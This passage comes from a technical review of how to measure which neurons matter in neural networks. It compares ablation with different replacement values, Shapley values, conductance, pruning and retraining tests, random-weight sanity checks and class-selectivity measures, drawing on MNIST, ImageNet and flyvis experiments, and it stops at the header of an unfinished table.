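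A general objection to ablation is that it can put the network into a state that never occurs in normal use. Shah, Ilyas and Mądry (2024), in *Decomposing and Editing Predictions by Modeling Model Computation*, accept that ablation isn't really removal. It shifts the later activations out of their usual range, and we measure the network's response to that shift. If accuracy falls, the network may have lost information it needed, or an unfamiliar combination of activations may have disrupted it.

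Li and Janson (2024), in *Optimal ablation for interpretability*, call these two effects deletion and spoofing. If a neuron's activation on a 4 is replaced by one typical of a 9, the later layers lose what the neuron had detected about the 4, and they also receive false evidence for a 9. To reduce the second effect, Li and Janson search for the constant that does the least damage on average:

$$a^* = \arg\min_a\ \mathbb{E}_x\Big[\mathcal{L}\big(F_a(x),\ F(x)\big)\Big]$$

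Here $F(x)$ is the normal output, $F_a(x)$ is the output with the activation fixed at $a$, and $\mathcal{L}$ measures how far apart they are. Li and Janson start with $a$ at the mean activation and improve it by gradient descent. A constant contains no information about the particular input, so every constant removes the same amount of information. If one constant changes the output more than another, the extra change must come from spoofing.

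By this measure, spoofing is often the larger effect. Li and Janson tested GPT-2 small, an early language model, on sentences in which Mary gives something to John and the model has to supply "John". They removed one component at a time, either an attention head or a whole block, both much larger than a neuron. For the median component, substituting the best constant did 11% as much damage as substituting zero, 33% as much as the mean, and 18% as much as the activation from another input. Even the best constant may cause some spoofing, since the later layers may not treat any constant as neutral.

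Counterfactual replacement also keeps the network close to conditions it normally encounters. It takes the activation from a closely matched input that lacks the information of interest. For the sentences above, that input is the same sentence with different names, and for a handwritten 4, it might be the same drawing with its top closed to make a 9. Good matches are hard to construct for most tasks, and the substituted activation still contains some information about the original input. Li and Janson found that optimal ablation ranked components much as counterfactual replacement did, with a rank correlation of 0.91. Replacing activations with their mean gave a correlation of 0.83, and replacing them with zero gave 0.59. The choice of replacement value therefore affects the ranking as well as the scores.

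Ablation has another limit whatever value replaces the neuron's output, as Morcos and Leavitt (2020) describe in *Towards falsifiable interpretability research*. Training adjusted all the other weights with the neuron present, so ablation can show that the finished network relies on the neuron, but not that a network has to learn such a neuron to do the task, or that having one is enough.

### Removing many neurons

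Researchers usually test a ranking by removing the top neuron, then the top two, and so on, and plotting accuracy against the number removed. If the ranking is good, the curve falls steeply when they start from the top and stays flat through many removals when they start from the bottom. Dalvi, Durrani and colleagues (2018), in *What Is One Grain of Sand in the Desert?*, tested rankings of neurons in translation and language models from both ends. In a separate test on classifiers that used those neurons, they kept only the top or bottom few per cent and set the rest to zero.

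Removing the top neurons can give quite a different impression from keeping only those neurons. In the two-neuron network, removing one neuron makes it seem useless, but keeping only that neuron preserves the whole output. Together, the two results show that the neurons are redundant. The results are reversed with $\min(h_1, h_2)$, where removing one neuron destroys the output and keeping only one preserves none of it.

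Keeping only a few neurons is also the harsher test, because almost every neuron then has a replacement value and the objection about unfamiliar states is strongest. One response is to retrain after each removal. Hooker, Erhan and colleagues did this for rankings of pixels in *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks* (2018). They replaced the highest-ranked pixels in every training and test image with the average colour, then trained new networks from scratch on the altered images, five for each setting.

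Hooker and colleagues measured the effect of retraining, starting with a network that correctly classified 76.7% of images from ImageNet, a large collection of photographs in 1,000 classes. Replacing a random 90% of the pixels in each image reduced the network's accuracy to 0.5%, but networks trained on such images reached 63.5%. The remaining tenth of the pixels therefore still contained most of the information needed, and most of the fall in accuracy came from the images being unlike those the first network was trained on.

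Hooker and colleagues also made an artificial dataset in which only 4 of 16 inputs were informative, and ranked the inputs in the worst possible order. Without retraining, accuracy soon fell as they removed the "top" inputs, so the wrong ranking looked good. With retraining, accuracy held until they had removed all 12 useless inputs. On real photographs, pixel rankings from plain gradients and integrated gradients did no better than random ones in the retraining test.

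The test can mislead when several inputs contain the same information, because accuracy may not fall until all of them are removed. *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain* (2023) warns against ranking methods by this test alone, because its results depend partly on the structure of the data, regardless of how good the network or the method is.

Retraining from scratch can't test a ranking of hidden neurons within a fully connected layer. A pixel has a fixed place in the image, but the neurons in such a layer are interchangeable before training. If we delete the ten highest-ranked neurons from a layer of 100 and start again with random weights, we get the same layer of 90 as if we had deleted the ten lowest-ranked. A test of the ranking therefore has to keep some of the trained weights.

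Mozer and Smolensky did this by continuing to train the trimmed network. Dalvi and colleagues left the main network unchanged and retrained only a simple classifier on the selected neurons' activations, much as Dhamdhere and colleagues did with their highest-ranked filters. Retraining the classifier shows which neurons contain useful information, whether or not the original network uses it.

### Shapley values

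The effect of removing a neuron depends on which others are present, so we can average over all the possibilities. The Shapley value, from a 1953 paper by the economist Lloyd Shapley on dividing the proceeds of a joint venture, is based on this idea. To calculate it, we start with every neuron removed and restore them one at a time in random order. A neuron's Shapley value is the gain in performance when it is restored, averaged over all possible orders.

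In the two-neuron network, whichever neuron returns first raises the output from 0 to 1, and the other adds nothing. Each comes first in half of the orders, so each has a Shapley value of ½. In general, for a network with a set $N$ of $n$ neurons,

$$\phi_j = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{S \subseteq N \setminus \{j\}} \frac{V(S \cup \{j\}) - V(S)}{\binom{n-1}{|S|}}$$

where $V(S)$ is the performance with only the neurons in $S$ working. $V$ can be one logit, accuracy over a dataset or any other measure. The binomial coefficient counts the sets of the same size as $S$, so that each size gets equal weight.

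The neurons' Shapley values add up to the performance of the full network minus its performance with every neuron removed. A neuron that never affects performance gets zero, and two neurons that are interchangeable in every combination get equal values. If we add two performance measures together, each neuron's Shapley value for the sum is the sum of its values for the two measures. No other way of dividing the total has all these properties.

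The Shapley value is still not a complete description. With the output $\min(h_1, h_2)$, the first neuron to return adds nothing and the second adds 1, so the values are again ½ each. The Shapley value therefore can't distinguish this network from the previous one, but single ablation can, since it gives (1, 1) for this network and (0, 0) for the previous one.

Shapley values for a whole network also share credit between layers. If one neuron's only effect is through another neuron in the next layer, and this pair produces an output of 1, each gets ½. Conductance divides the output separately for each layer, so it gives each neuron 1. We should therefore expect the two methods to give different rankings when neurons from different layers are in one list.

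The formula involves every subset of the neurons, which is out of the question for 200 neurons, let alone for Inception-v3, the ImageNet classifier that Ghorbani and Zou studied, with its 17,216 filters. They combined three shortcuts:

- They sampled random orders and averaged the results, removing filters one by one from the full network.
- They stopped each run once performance had fallen below a threshold, and counted the contributions of the remaining filters as zero.
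- They kept a running confidence interval for each filter and continued sampling only those whose interval still included the cut-off for the top 100.

The last of these comes from research on multi-armed bandits, the problem of finding the best-paying slot machines in as few plays as possible. On a smaller network with 2,976 filters, it cut the samples needed for most filters from around 100,000 to under 10,000, and its estimates had a rank correlation of 0.988 with the slower ones.

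Inception-v3's accuracy depends heavily on a few filters. When Ghorbani and Zou removed the 10 with the highest Shapley values, accuracy fell from 74% to 38%, and removing the top 20 cut it to 8%. Removing 20 random filters made no difference. When they ranked filters by conductance instead, they had to remove about twice as many to lower accuracy as much. For pictures of carousels, removing the top 10 filters for that class left accuracy at 20% with the Shapley ranking and 64% with conductance.

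This comparison favours the Shapley value, because Ghorbani and Zou replaced filters with their means both to calculate it and to test it, whereas conductance doesn't involve the means. A more practical result doesn't depend on the comparison. In a network that classifies faces as male or female, removing the filters with the most negative Shapley values for accuracy on a balanced test set raised accuracy on Black women's faces from 54.7% to 81.9%.

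### The ImageNet tests of conductance

Dhamdhere and colleagues point out that when an importance score looks odd, it is hard to tell whether the problem is in the score or the network. Researchers can avoid this by building a network whose important neurons they know in advance. For an ordinary trained network, ablation is the usual check, and Dhamdhere and colleagues used it on an earlier Inception-family network with 5,484 filters.

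They took 100 ImageNet images and found the ten filters with the highest conductance for each. They then ablated these filters one at a time, setting each filter's bias to minus infinity so that its ReLU always gave zero, and recorded how far the logit of the predicted class fell. They repeated the process for three other scores and calculated how well each score correlated with the fall:

| Score | Correlation with single ablation |
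|---|---|
| Gradient × activation | 0.92 |
| Conductance | 0.79 |
| Internal influence | 0.487 |
| Activation | 0.07 |

Conductance comes second, but Dhamdhere and colleagues warn that the test favours gradient times activation, which estimates what single ablation measures. Gradient times activation and single ablation should agree unless the network's response is strongly nonlinear as the activation falls to zero. In the two-neuron network, both give (0, 0) even though the neurons jointly produce the output. A high correlation here is evidence that a score predicts single ablations, but not that it divides the decision correctly.

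The test is more informative about internal influence and activation, whose poor results can't be explained away in the same way. However, it covers only the top ten filters under each score, so it doesn't reveal important filters that ranked low.

A cumulative test avoids some of the bias. Dhamdhere and colleagues removed filters in order of conductance until the network changed its prediction, which took 3.7 filters on average. Three of the 100 images needed more than ten, and none needed more than 16. When they removed the top ten filters by internal influence instead, the prediction changed for only 5 images.

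In a harder test, Shah and colleagues removed random groups of filters and checked whether the sum of the filters' individual scores predicted the change in the network's margin, which is the logit of the correct class minus the highest other logit. They removed 5% of the filters at a time from an ImageNet network with 22,720 filters. Predictions from single-ablation scores had a correlation of only 0.34 with the actual margins, and conductance and internal influence did worse. Shah and colleagues' own scores reached 0.65, but they had fitted these scores by linear regression to the results of 100,000 other random removals. This gave the scores an advantage on the test, as gradient times activation has on single ablations.

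The two-neuron network shows why even the regression can't be perfect. The output is 1 with both neurons present, 1 with either alone and 0 with neither. The best-fitting scores are ½ for each neuron plus a constant of ¼, which predict 1.25, 0.75 and 0.25 for these three cases, each off by ¼. No fixed score per neuron can reproduce all these results, because each neuron's effect depends on whether the other is present.

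Even so, imperfect scores can pick out useful targets. Shah and colleagues used their scores to choose eight filters, and ablating these cut the ImageNet network's accuracy on chain-link fences from 66% to 20% without reducing its overall accuracy.

### Matching the score to the replacement

If different replacement values give different answers, a score designed for one may fail a test that uses another. In *FlyHack*, Dhawan (2026) measured how much this matters in flyvis, a network small enough to test exhaustively. Flyvis copies the wiring of the fruit fly's visual system and learned to estimate motion in films. It has 604 adjustable connection strengths, each covering all the connections from one type of cell to another. Dhawan tested these connections rather than neurons, replacing the signal through each of the 604 in turn, in ten trained copies of the network.

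The best-performing score was a close relative of gradient times activation. For a neuron, the corresponding formula would be

$$\text{score}_j = (h_j - r_j)\,\frac{\partial F}{\partial h_j}$$

where $r_j$ is the replacement value. With $r_j = 0$ this is ordinary gradient times activation. Dhawan calculated scores for three kinds of replacement and averaged the results over two responses to motion. The held-out mean in the table is an average taken over other films, excluding the one being tested.

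| Replacement assumed by the score | Replacement used in the test | Rank correlation | Share of the true top 20 found |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zero | Zero | 0.89 | 50% |
| Zero | Held-out mean | 0.13 | 49% |
| Held-out mean | Held-out mean | 0.87 | 66% |
| Zero | Counterfactual | 0.12 | 48% |
| Counterfactual | Counterfactual | 0.79 | 57% |

When the replacement differs from the one a score was designed for, the correlation over all 604 connections almost vanishes. The top of the ranking changes much less. A score designed for replacement with zero still finds about half of the 20 connections that matter most under another replacement. Dhawan concludes that the effect sizes are meaningful only for the intervention the scores were designed for. The match matters less to someone who only wants a short list of candidates.

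Dhawan also adapted integrated gradients to each replacement. The adapted method had a rank correlation of about 0.48 for the held-out mean, compared with 0.87 for the simpler method. Dhamdhere and colleagues' warning probably applies here too, because the test replaced one unit at a time.

A good ranking of single connections didn't identify a small set that could reproduce the network's normal responses on its own. Dhawan kept only the top-ranked connections, set the rest to zero and checked whether the network responded normally on at least six of eight clips. Even with connections ranked by their true individual effects, the network needed a median of 320 of the 604 to meet that threshold.

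Another experiment in the same work shows how a replacement value can leak the answer. Dhawan replaced each signal with its average over the same clip, and a search then found sets of only four or five connections that seemed to reproduce the network's responses. Most of these sets contained no path from the light-sensitive cells to the output. The averages differed from clip to clip, so they contained information about what was in the clip. The same leak could happen with digits if we explained the network's response to a 4 by replacing activations with their averages over other 4s.

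### Controls

If removing the top ten neurons halves accuracy, we need to know what removing ten others would do. Most tests therefore include random rankings. Morcos and colleagues, for example, averaged their curves over ten random orders. Hooker and colleagues also compared each pixel ranking with an edge detector, which doesn't use the network. Ideally, the random neurons come from the same layers as the top-ranked ones. Ghorbani and Zou's most important filters were more common in early layers, where damage can spread through the rest of the network, so part of the effect of removing them may be due to their layer.

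A test also needs several networks trained from different random starting weights. Flyvis comes in 50 trained copies, and Dhawan switched off the same eight cell types in all of them. In 40 copies, this almost abolished the normal responses to motion, which survived for at most two of the eight clips. In two copies, they survived for at least six. A researcher with only one copy could have got either result. Dalvi and colleagues used agreement between networks to rank neurons. They trained several networks on the same task and scored each neuron by its highest correlation with any neuron in another network, assuming that important neurons tend to have counterparts in other networks.

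The last control is to apply the method to a network that has learned nothing. In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) did this with saliency maps, which are pictures of pixel scores. They replaced a trained network's weights with random numbers, layer by layer from the output down, and compared the maps before and after. They also trained networks on randomly shuffled labels, which the networks could only memorize. A method that gives the same map for these networks as for the original can't be revealing what the original learned.

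Guided backpropagation, a popular method that discards negative gradients at each ReLU, failed because its maps hardly changed even when all the weights were random. Plain gradients passed. Integrated gradients and gradient times input gave a mixed result, because the signs in their maps were scrambled but the maps still looked like the object in the picture. Both methods multiply by the pixel values, so the object's shape stays visible whatever the weights are. The effect was especially strong on MNIST, where the background pixels are zero. A follow-up, *Investigating sanity checks for saliency maps with image and text classification* (2021), left out this multiplication and found that DeepLIFT and other methods that don't alter the gradients respond to random weights.

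The same check is easy to run on neuron scores. Raw activation fails it, since randomizing the output weights leaves every hidden activation unchanged. Gradient times activation does change, but neurons with large activations still tend to get large positive or negative scores, so rankings by absolute value could look similar before and after randomization.

Random-weight controls have also exposed a problem with sparse autoencoders, a more recent method. A sparse autoencoder is a second network that re-expresses a model's activations as a larger set of features, few of which are active at once. Researchers often evaluate these features by having a language model describe what each one responds to, then testing whether the description identifies text that activates the feature. In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues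 (2025) ran this test on language models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters. In many settings, features from models with random weights scored about as well as features from trained ones.

Features from random models mostly responded to one or a few particular words or word fragments, while those from trained models became more varied in the later layers. The score didn't reflect this difference. The gap in scores between trained and random models was wider for the smallest models than for the largest, so testing only small models could have made the score look sound.

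## Which neurons matter in small image classifiers?

In 2018, Shrikumar and colleagues tested several of these scores on a small convolutional network that classifies MNIST digits. For each image, they found the 10% of neurons in a layer whose activations differed most from their values on an all-black image, and reset those neurons to the black-image values. They measured the output as the highest logit minus the average of all ten, and used the sum of the reset neurons' scores to predict how far it would fall. The error is the difference between the predicted and actual change.

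| Score | Mean error, first convolutional layer | Mean error, second convolutional layer |
|---|---|---|
| Conductance ("neuron integrated gradients"), 10 steps | 457.9 | 255.5 |
| Gradient × change in activation | 457.3 | 255.3 |
| DeepLIFT, Rescale rule only | 454.4 | 255.1 |
| DeepLIFT, default settings | 422.2 | 145.7 |

The first three methods almost tie. Using 100 steps for conductance instead of 10 left the error in the second layer at 255.7, so coarse steps don't explain the near tie. More likely, the network's biases were small compared with its activations, so the three methods gave nearly the same scores.

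For this network, a single gradient predicted the effect of the removals as well as a path of gradients did. Shrikumar and colleagues warn that this may not hold for other networks, because saturation can make gradients misleading, as in the two-neuron network.

The tie is also weak evidence about rankings. The test adds up the scores of a group of neurons already chosen by their change in activation, so two methods could rank those neurons in opposite orders and still have the same error.

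Only default DeepLIFT stands out, with an error 43% lower than conductance's in the second layer and 8% lower in the first. It uses the RevealCancel rule in the fully connected layers. DeepLIFT with only the Rescale rule ties with the other methods, so the gain must come from RevealCancel's separate treatment of positive and negative changes. This may mean that neurons in this network often offset one another.

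### Removing every neuron in turn

In a small enough network, there is no need to predict the effect of a removal. Meyes, Lu and colleagues (2019), in *Ablation Studies in Artificial Neural Networks*, trained a 784-20-10-10 network without biases to read MNIST digits with 94.6% accuracy. They then removed each of the 20 neurons in the first hidden layer. Some of the results were:

| Neuron removed | Fall in accuracy (percentage points) | Effect on particular digits |
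|---|---|---|
| 12 | 44.5 | 1, 4, 7 and 9 each fall by more than 80 |
| 3 | 25.4 | 5 improves by 5.7 |
| 20 | 14.6 | mainly 1, 6 and 9 suffer |
| 19 | 11.6 | almost only 1 suffers |
| 6 | 1.4 | little effect on any digit |

Neuron 19 is the easiest of these to describe, but several others matter more to overall accuracy. Three other neurons were about as dispensable as neuron 6. The incoming weights of all four had hardly changed from their random starting values.

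Meyes and colleagues turned this observation into a score by comparing the distribution of each neuron's incoming weights before and after training. In 20 more networks, removing neurons whose distributions had changed more tended to do more damage. The score requires no test images, but it could miss a neuron whose weights had grown equally in both directions, because the statistical test they used mainly detects whether one set of numbers tends to be larger than the other.

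Accuracy on 5s may have improved after removing neuron 3 only because the network answered "5" more often. This measure counts only the images that really are 5s, so a network that answered "5" to everything would get all of them right. Answering "5" more often would also fit the large fall in overall accuracy. Meyes and colleagues suggest that selective removals might eventually make a network better, but the improvement on 5s may not be an example of this.

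Removing two neurons together often did more damage than the two single removals added together. Removing both neurons 12 and 19 made the network misread more than half of the 6s that it had read correctly with either one removed alone. Meyes and colleagues interpret this as redundancy, meaning that each neuron can stand in for the other. But the two neurons could also detect different things. If each contributes separate evidence for "6", removing one may only reduce the lead of "6" over the other digits, while removing both may eliminate it.

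A layer of 20 neurons is very narrow, which helps explain why removing one neuron could lower accuracy by 44.5 points. In *Under the Hood of Neural Networks*, Meyes, Waubert de Puiseau and colleagues (2020) used wider networks, with three convolutional layers of 64 filters and two fully connected layers of 512 neurons. They trained one each on MNIST, Fashion-MNIST and Kuzushiji-MNIST, which contains handwritten Japanese characters in the same format. Removing smaller shares of a layer at random barely changed accuracy, so they reported results for removing half. The damage still varied by class, and in the MNIST network accuracy fell most on 7s and least on 3s.

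One study tested whether removing neurons does the most harm to the classes that are hardest for a network. The correlations were 0.26 for MNIST, 0.48 for Fashion-MNIST and 0.60 for Kuzushiji-MNIST, but with only ten classes in each set, none was statistically significant.

Meyes and colleagues also compared three possible signs of a neuron's importance: how active it is, how selective it is for one class, and how much removing it harms accuracy. They arranged all the neurons on a map, with similarly behaving neurons close together, and coloured the map by each measure. The patterns didn't match; for example, the neurons most selective for trousers weren't always the most active on pictures of trousers. Meyes and colleagues concluded that no single measure is enough to describe a neuron's role. They relied largely on comparing the maps by eye, but their conclusion fits the differences between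 scores in Mozer and Smolensky's tiny network. Meyes and colleagues add that removing a neuron can't show whether it is important by itself or only as part of a longer path through the network.

*Neural Ideals and Neural Codes* (2026) provides weaker evidence that importance is spread out. It examines the outgoing weights of the last hidden layer in an MNIST network with layers of 64 and 16 neurons, and concludes that the classifier doesn't rely on any single neuron. Outgoing weights alone can't establish this, for the reasons Mozer and Smolensky gave, and the 20-neuron network shows how much one neuron can matter.

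### Do different rankings agree?

If two quite different methods pick the same neurons, the ranking is less likely to be an accident of either method. *Neuron ranking* (Adamczewski and Park, 2019) compared two such methods on a reduced version of LeNet-5, an early convolutional network for reading digits. The reduced network had layers of 10 filters, 20 filters, 100 neurons and 25 neurons.

One ranking used Shapley values, with accuracy on held-out images as the measure of performance. For layers of up to 25 units, they went through every subset of the layer, and for the larger layer they used samples. The other ranking was learned. They froze the trained weights and multiplied the total entering each neuron's activation function by a new number, its importance switch:

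$$h_j = \max\big(0,\ s_j z_j\big), \qquad s_j \ge 0, \qquad \sum_j s_j = 1$$

Here $z_j$ is the neuron's usual total before ReLU. The switches in a layer must add up to 1, so turning one up means turning others down. Training adjusts the switches to make the correct labels more probable, with a penalty for moving too far from a starting assumption that treats all the neurons alike.

Adamczewski and Park list the top five units in each layer, or the top ten in the layer of 100. Counting the units that appear in both lists, and working out how many would do so by chance, gives:

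| Layer | Expected by chance | Shared on Fashion-MNIST | Shared on MNIST |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 filters | 2.5 of 5 | 4 | 3 |
| 20 filters | 1.25 of 5 | 2 | 4 |
| 100 neurons | 1 of 10 | 3 | 5 |
| 25 neurons | 1 of 5 | 5 | 2 |

The overlap is above chance in every layer, but only slightly in some. Adamczewski and Park put most weight on the perfect match in the 25-neuron layer. But they also report that every unit numbered above 9 in that layer scored very low on both methods. This is strange because the numbering of hidden neurons is arbitrary. The pattern would make sense if this were really the output layer, with one unit for each of the ten classes and 15 spares. In that case, both methods would only have separated the used outputs from the unused ones, and chance alone would give 2.5 matches out of 5 among the used outputs. The agreement in the other three layers doesn't depend on this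 explanation.

They also found that the highest-ranked filters in the first layer picked out parts of a digit, such as the top or bottom of a 2, and produced smoother maps than unimportant filters, which traced ragged outlines. Some important filters covered different parts of the digit, and others overlapped. The paper illustrates this with four important filters and one unimportant one per dataset, so it's more a description of examples than a general finding.

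Two rankings can agree and both be wrong. Molchanov, Mallya and colleagues (2019), in *Importance Estimation for Neural Network Pruning*, compared rankings with the actual effects of removal. Their smallest network was another LeNet, which classified 73% of CIFAR-10 images correctly. Its first layer had only 16 filters, so they could try every possible set of filters to remove. When they removed only a few, choosing the least harmful removal at each step worked nearly as well as finding the best set.

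They then pruned all the hidden layers this way, without retraining, and compared the result with methods that needed less computation. Pruning with a gradient-based estimate, derived from Mozer and Smolensky's imaginary dial, removed nearly as many neurons as the step-by-step search before the loss passed a set limit. Ranking neurons by the size of their weights did no better than removing them at random.

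Many modern networks rescale each filter's output to a standard range. Molchanov and colleagues tested ResNet-18, an 18-layer network that reached 94.8% accuracy on CIFAR-10. When they put the dial that scales each filter's output after this step, the gradient estimate had a rank correlation of 0.92 with the true effects. With the dial before it, the correlation fell to 0.30. The rescaling probably cancels most of the dial's effect, which makes an important filter look useless.

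Rankings also went out of date as pruning continued. A ranking made once at the start did clearly worse than one recomputed after each round, even when it was based on the true effects of removing each neuron. We would expect this if neurons can substitute for one another, since removing one makes its substitute essential.

The gradient estimate doesn't always do so well. *Pruning by Explaining* (2019) describes tests on artificial datasets of points in a plane, with two or four classes. With 1,000 of 3,000 hidden neurons removed, networks pruned by gradient-based scores misclassified a large share of the points, while relevance propagation did best among the scores calculated from sample points. If the gradients are those of the loss, this may be because they almost vanish for points the network already classifies confidently. Those points then have little effect on the ranking, even though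 removing a third of the neurons can easily move the boundary past them.

### Pruning before and after training

The effect of losing many neurons is easiest to see in a network with only two inputs, because its answers can fill a picture. Hobson (2022), in *Neural Networks, More than you wanted to Show*, trained a network with 20 hidden ReLU neurons to decide whether a point in a square lies inside a circle. (Hobson meant the circle to cover half the square. The code compares the squared distance from the centre with the radius instead of the radius squared, so the circle covers about 63%, but this doesn't affect the argument.)

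The complete network had a loss of 0.117. Removing neuron 14 raised it only to 0.119. Hobson then removed neurons at random, 1,000 times for each setting:

| Chance of keeping each neuron | Mean loss |
|---|---|
| 75% | 0.58 |
| 50% | 0.88 |
| 25% | 1.03 |

A network that always gave each answer a probability of 50% would have a loss of 0.69. The average network with half its neurons missing had a higher loss, because it often gave the wrong answer a high probability.

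Four of the neurons always pushed the answer towards "inside", wherever the point was. Each of the others cut off one edge of the square by responding to points far enough in some direction and pushing the answer there towards "outside". When a random set of neurons worked well, the set of all the others usually did too. Hobson suspects this is because a good set is a balanced one, with neurons covering the top, bottom, left and right. Since the whole network is balanced, removing a balanced set leaves another balanced set. A ranking of individual neurons can't capture this, because the value of a neuron on the left depends on how many others already cover the left. Deeper networks might behave differently.

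Hobson's second experiment compared pruning a network before training with pruning it after. The networks used two hidden layers of 50 neurons to separate points on a spiral. Hobson replaced each removed neuron with its mean activation. Removing a random half of each hidden layer after training often left large areas misclassified, but networks with the same neurons removed before training learned the task well.

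Hobson then removed the neurons whose activations varied least across the training data, and this time the trained network's picture looked the same as before. When Hobson removed the same neurons from the untrained network and trained the rest, the picture was similar and the weights of the two networks were clearly correlated. Both training runs began from the same random weights, which allowed their neurons to be matched but also explains some of the correlation.

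Hobson concludes that some neurons do almost nothing and that the rest often take on similar roles without them, which matches the four idle neurons in the MNIST network. But a neuron that varies little can still matter if large weights later in the network magnify that variation.

Retraining can repair a lot of damage. Meyes and colleagues removed a quarter of the filters from either of the two most sensitive layers of VGG-19, a large ImageNet classifier. After one pass through the training data, top-five accuracy (how often the right class is among the model's five highest-ranked answers) was within a percentage point of the original. When they removed about 80% of the filters in one of these layers, accuracy after retraining was still less than four points below the original.

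If retraining can repair so much, the initial damage may be a poor guide to which neurons to prune. Feng, Tao and Wang (2024) tested this in *Is Oracle Pruning the True Oracle?* by training about 37,000 models. In most tests they removed half the filters in each layer, recorded the loss, retrained the network and measured its final performance. For a tiny LeNet with ten units per layer on MNIST, the networks with the lowest loss just after pruning tended to perform best after retraining. For a 56-layer network on CIFAR-10, the correlation was negligible. They attribute the change mainly to increasing task difficulty. The ranking that best identifies which neurons a trained network depends on may therefore be of little use for deciding which to prune.

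### The largest weights

People who prune networks often remove the smallest weights, assuming that large weights matter more. *Are the High-Weight Neurons the Important Ones in Image Classification Neural Networks?* (Chen, Yin and colleagues, 2026) tests this assumption with LeNet-5, ResNet-18 and ResNet-50 on CIFAR-10 and Mini-ImageNet, a set of 60,000 photographs in 100 classes.

In the paper, "neuron" means a single weight. Setting a weight to zero cuts one connection but leaves the neuron working, so the results are about the size of weights and don't show which hidden neurons matter.

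Chen and colleagues set weights to zero one at a time and ranked them by the effect on accuracy. At most about 25% of the weights in the top 10% of this ranking were also among the largest 10% of weights. Two unrelated rankings would overlap by 10%, so a weight's size is a weak guide to its importance. The comparison is most reliable for LeNet-5, because in larger networks with millions of weights, removing one changes accuracy by little more than noise.

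Changing many weights together gave a different impression. Adding the same small amount to each of the largest 10% of weights in ResNet-18 lowered its accuracy on CIFAR-10 by 45 points. The same change lowered accuracy by 15 points when applied to the next 10% of weights, and by about 6 points when applied to a random 10%. Multiplying the largest weights by a constant lowered accuracy even more, but that test is less fair because it changes large weights by larger amounts.

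In the last experiment, Chen and colleagues set a group of weights to zero, kept them there and retrained the rest for 20 passes through the data. Both ResNets recovered from losing any tenth of their weights except the largest tenth. Without the largest tenth, accuracy on CIFAR-10 stayed near 10%, the level of guessing. When the researchers divided that tenth into narrower bands, almost all the damage that retraining couldn't repair came from removing a band near the top 0.1%.

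This narrow band may simply reflect the scale factors in ResNets, which normalize each filter's output and then multiply it by such a factor. The factors usually start at 1, far above a typical weight, and ResNet-50 has about 26,600 of them, or roughly 0.1% of its parameters. If the ranking included them, setting that band to zero would disable whole filters. LeNet-5, which normally has no such factors, lost accuracy but stayed above chance. However, this explanation is only a guess, because Chen and colleagues define their weights as those inside filters. They report no measure of variation between runs, and they note that part of the failure to recover may come from the network's reduced capacity.

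### Strokes, loops and simpler cues

3Blue1Brown drew each first-layer neuron's weights as an image for the digit-reading network with two layers of 16 neurons. The aim was to see whether the first layer detects short edges, as one might expect, for the second to combine into strokes and loops. The images looked almost random, with some loose blobs and no clear edges. Feucht and Bau describe neurons in other MNIST networks that do respond to lines and curves, but a network can evidently read most digits without such neurons.

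A fully connected network has no built-in information about which pixels are neighbours. If we shuffled the pixels of every image in the same way, the network could learn the task just as well, although people could no longer see the strokes. The digits in MNIST are also centred and about the same size, so a network can learn a lot from where the ink falls.

Pruning makes these cues easier to see. Heavy pruning of the later layers of one MNIST network, which had two hidden layers of 32 neurons, left few enough connections to follow by eye. The pruned network still classified 93.5% of test images correctly, and it worked largely by ruling digits out. Some neurons responded to ink in the middle of the image, near the corners or at the extreme edges, where a 0 has none, and so counted against "0". The logit for "2" was the same for every image, so the network classified an image as "2" whenever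 the evidence against the other digits was strong enough.

Some of the cues came from the way the dataset was made. The makers of MNIST shifted each digit to put its centre of mass at the centre of the image. A 7 has most of its ink near the top, so centring moves it down and its tail ends close to the bottom edge, while a 1 is balanced and stays further from the edge. The network used ink near the bottom edge as evidence against "1", a rule that would fail if the digits were centred differently. This is only one network, and pruning may have favoured simple cues, but the rule shows how a neuron can matter a lot to accuracy without detecting anything a person would call part of a digit.

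Neurons that rule out a digit also complicate the scores. A neuron that detects "not a 0" is inactive on a typical 0, so its activation and its gradient times activation are both zero, even though its inactivity helps the network classify the image as a 0. Setting the neuron to zero also changes nothing on those images. It harms performance on the other digits, some of which the network may then misclassify as 0s.

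## Are the neurons that matter most the ones that respond to a single class?

A neuron that is active only on 4s is easy to describe, so people who explain neural networks often choose such neurons as examples. But the network may not depend on them more than on other neurons. Meyes and colleagues found that some neurons mattered to most classes, some only to particular classes and some not at all. Other groups have tested whether selective neurons matter more, and their results only partly agree.

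### Measuring selectivity

Morcos and colleagues used a class selectivity index based on similar measures in neuroscience. We average a neuron's activation over the test images of each class, then compare the highest of these averages, $\mu_{\max}$, with the mean over all the other classes, $\mu_{\text{rest}}$:

$$\text{selectivity} = \frac{\mu_{\max} - \mu_{\text{rest}}}{\mu_{\max} + \mu_{\text{rest}}}$$

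The index is 0 if the neuron's average activation is the same for every class and 1 if the neuron responds to only one class. Morcos and colleagues point out that a neuron with a little information about every class gets a low index.

Mutual information gives such neurons more credit. It measures how much we learn about the class from the state of the neuron. Amjad, Liu and Geiger (2018), in *Understanding Individual Neuron Importance Using Information Theory*, recorded only whether each neuron was active or not. If $T$ is that record and $Y$ is the class,

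$$I(T;Y) = H(T) - H(T\mid Y), \qquad H(T) = -\sum_t p(t)\log_2 p(t)$$

The entropy $H(T)$ measures how unpredictable the neuron's state is, in bits, and $H(T\mid Y)$ is the unpredictability that remains once we know the class. Mutual information is also an average over the classes:

$$I(T;Y) = \sum_y p(y)\,D_y, \qquad D_y = \sum_t p(t\mid y)\log_2\frac{p(t\mid y)}{p(t)}$$

Here $D_y$ is the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how much the neuron's behaviour on class $y$ differs from its behaviour over all images. Amjad and colleagues call the largest $D_y$ the neuron's KL selectivity.

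Suppose a neuron has an activation of 1 on every image of a 4 and 0 on all other images, and the ten digits are equally common. Its selectivity index is (1 − 0)/(1 + 0) = 1. It is active on a tenth of the images, so its entropy is 0.1 × log₂ 10 + 0.9 × log₂(10/9) ≈ 0.47 bits. The digit determines its state, so its mutual information is also 0.47 bits. Its divergence is log₂ 10 ≈ 3.32 bits for 4s and 0.15 bits for every other digit, so its KL selectivity is 3.32. The table compares it with three other invented neurons.

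| Neuron is active on | Selectivity index | Entropy | Mutual information | KL selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
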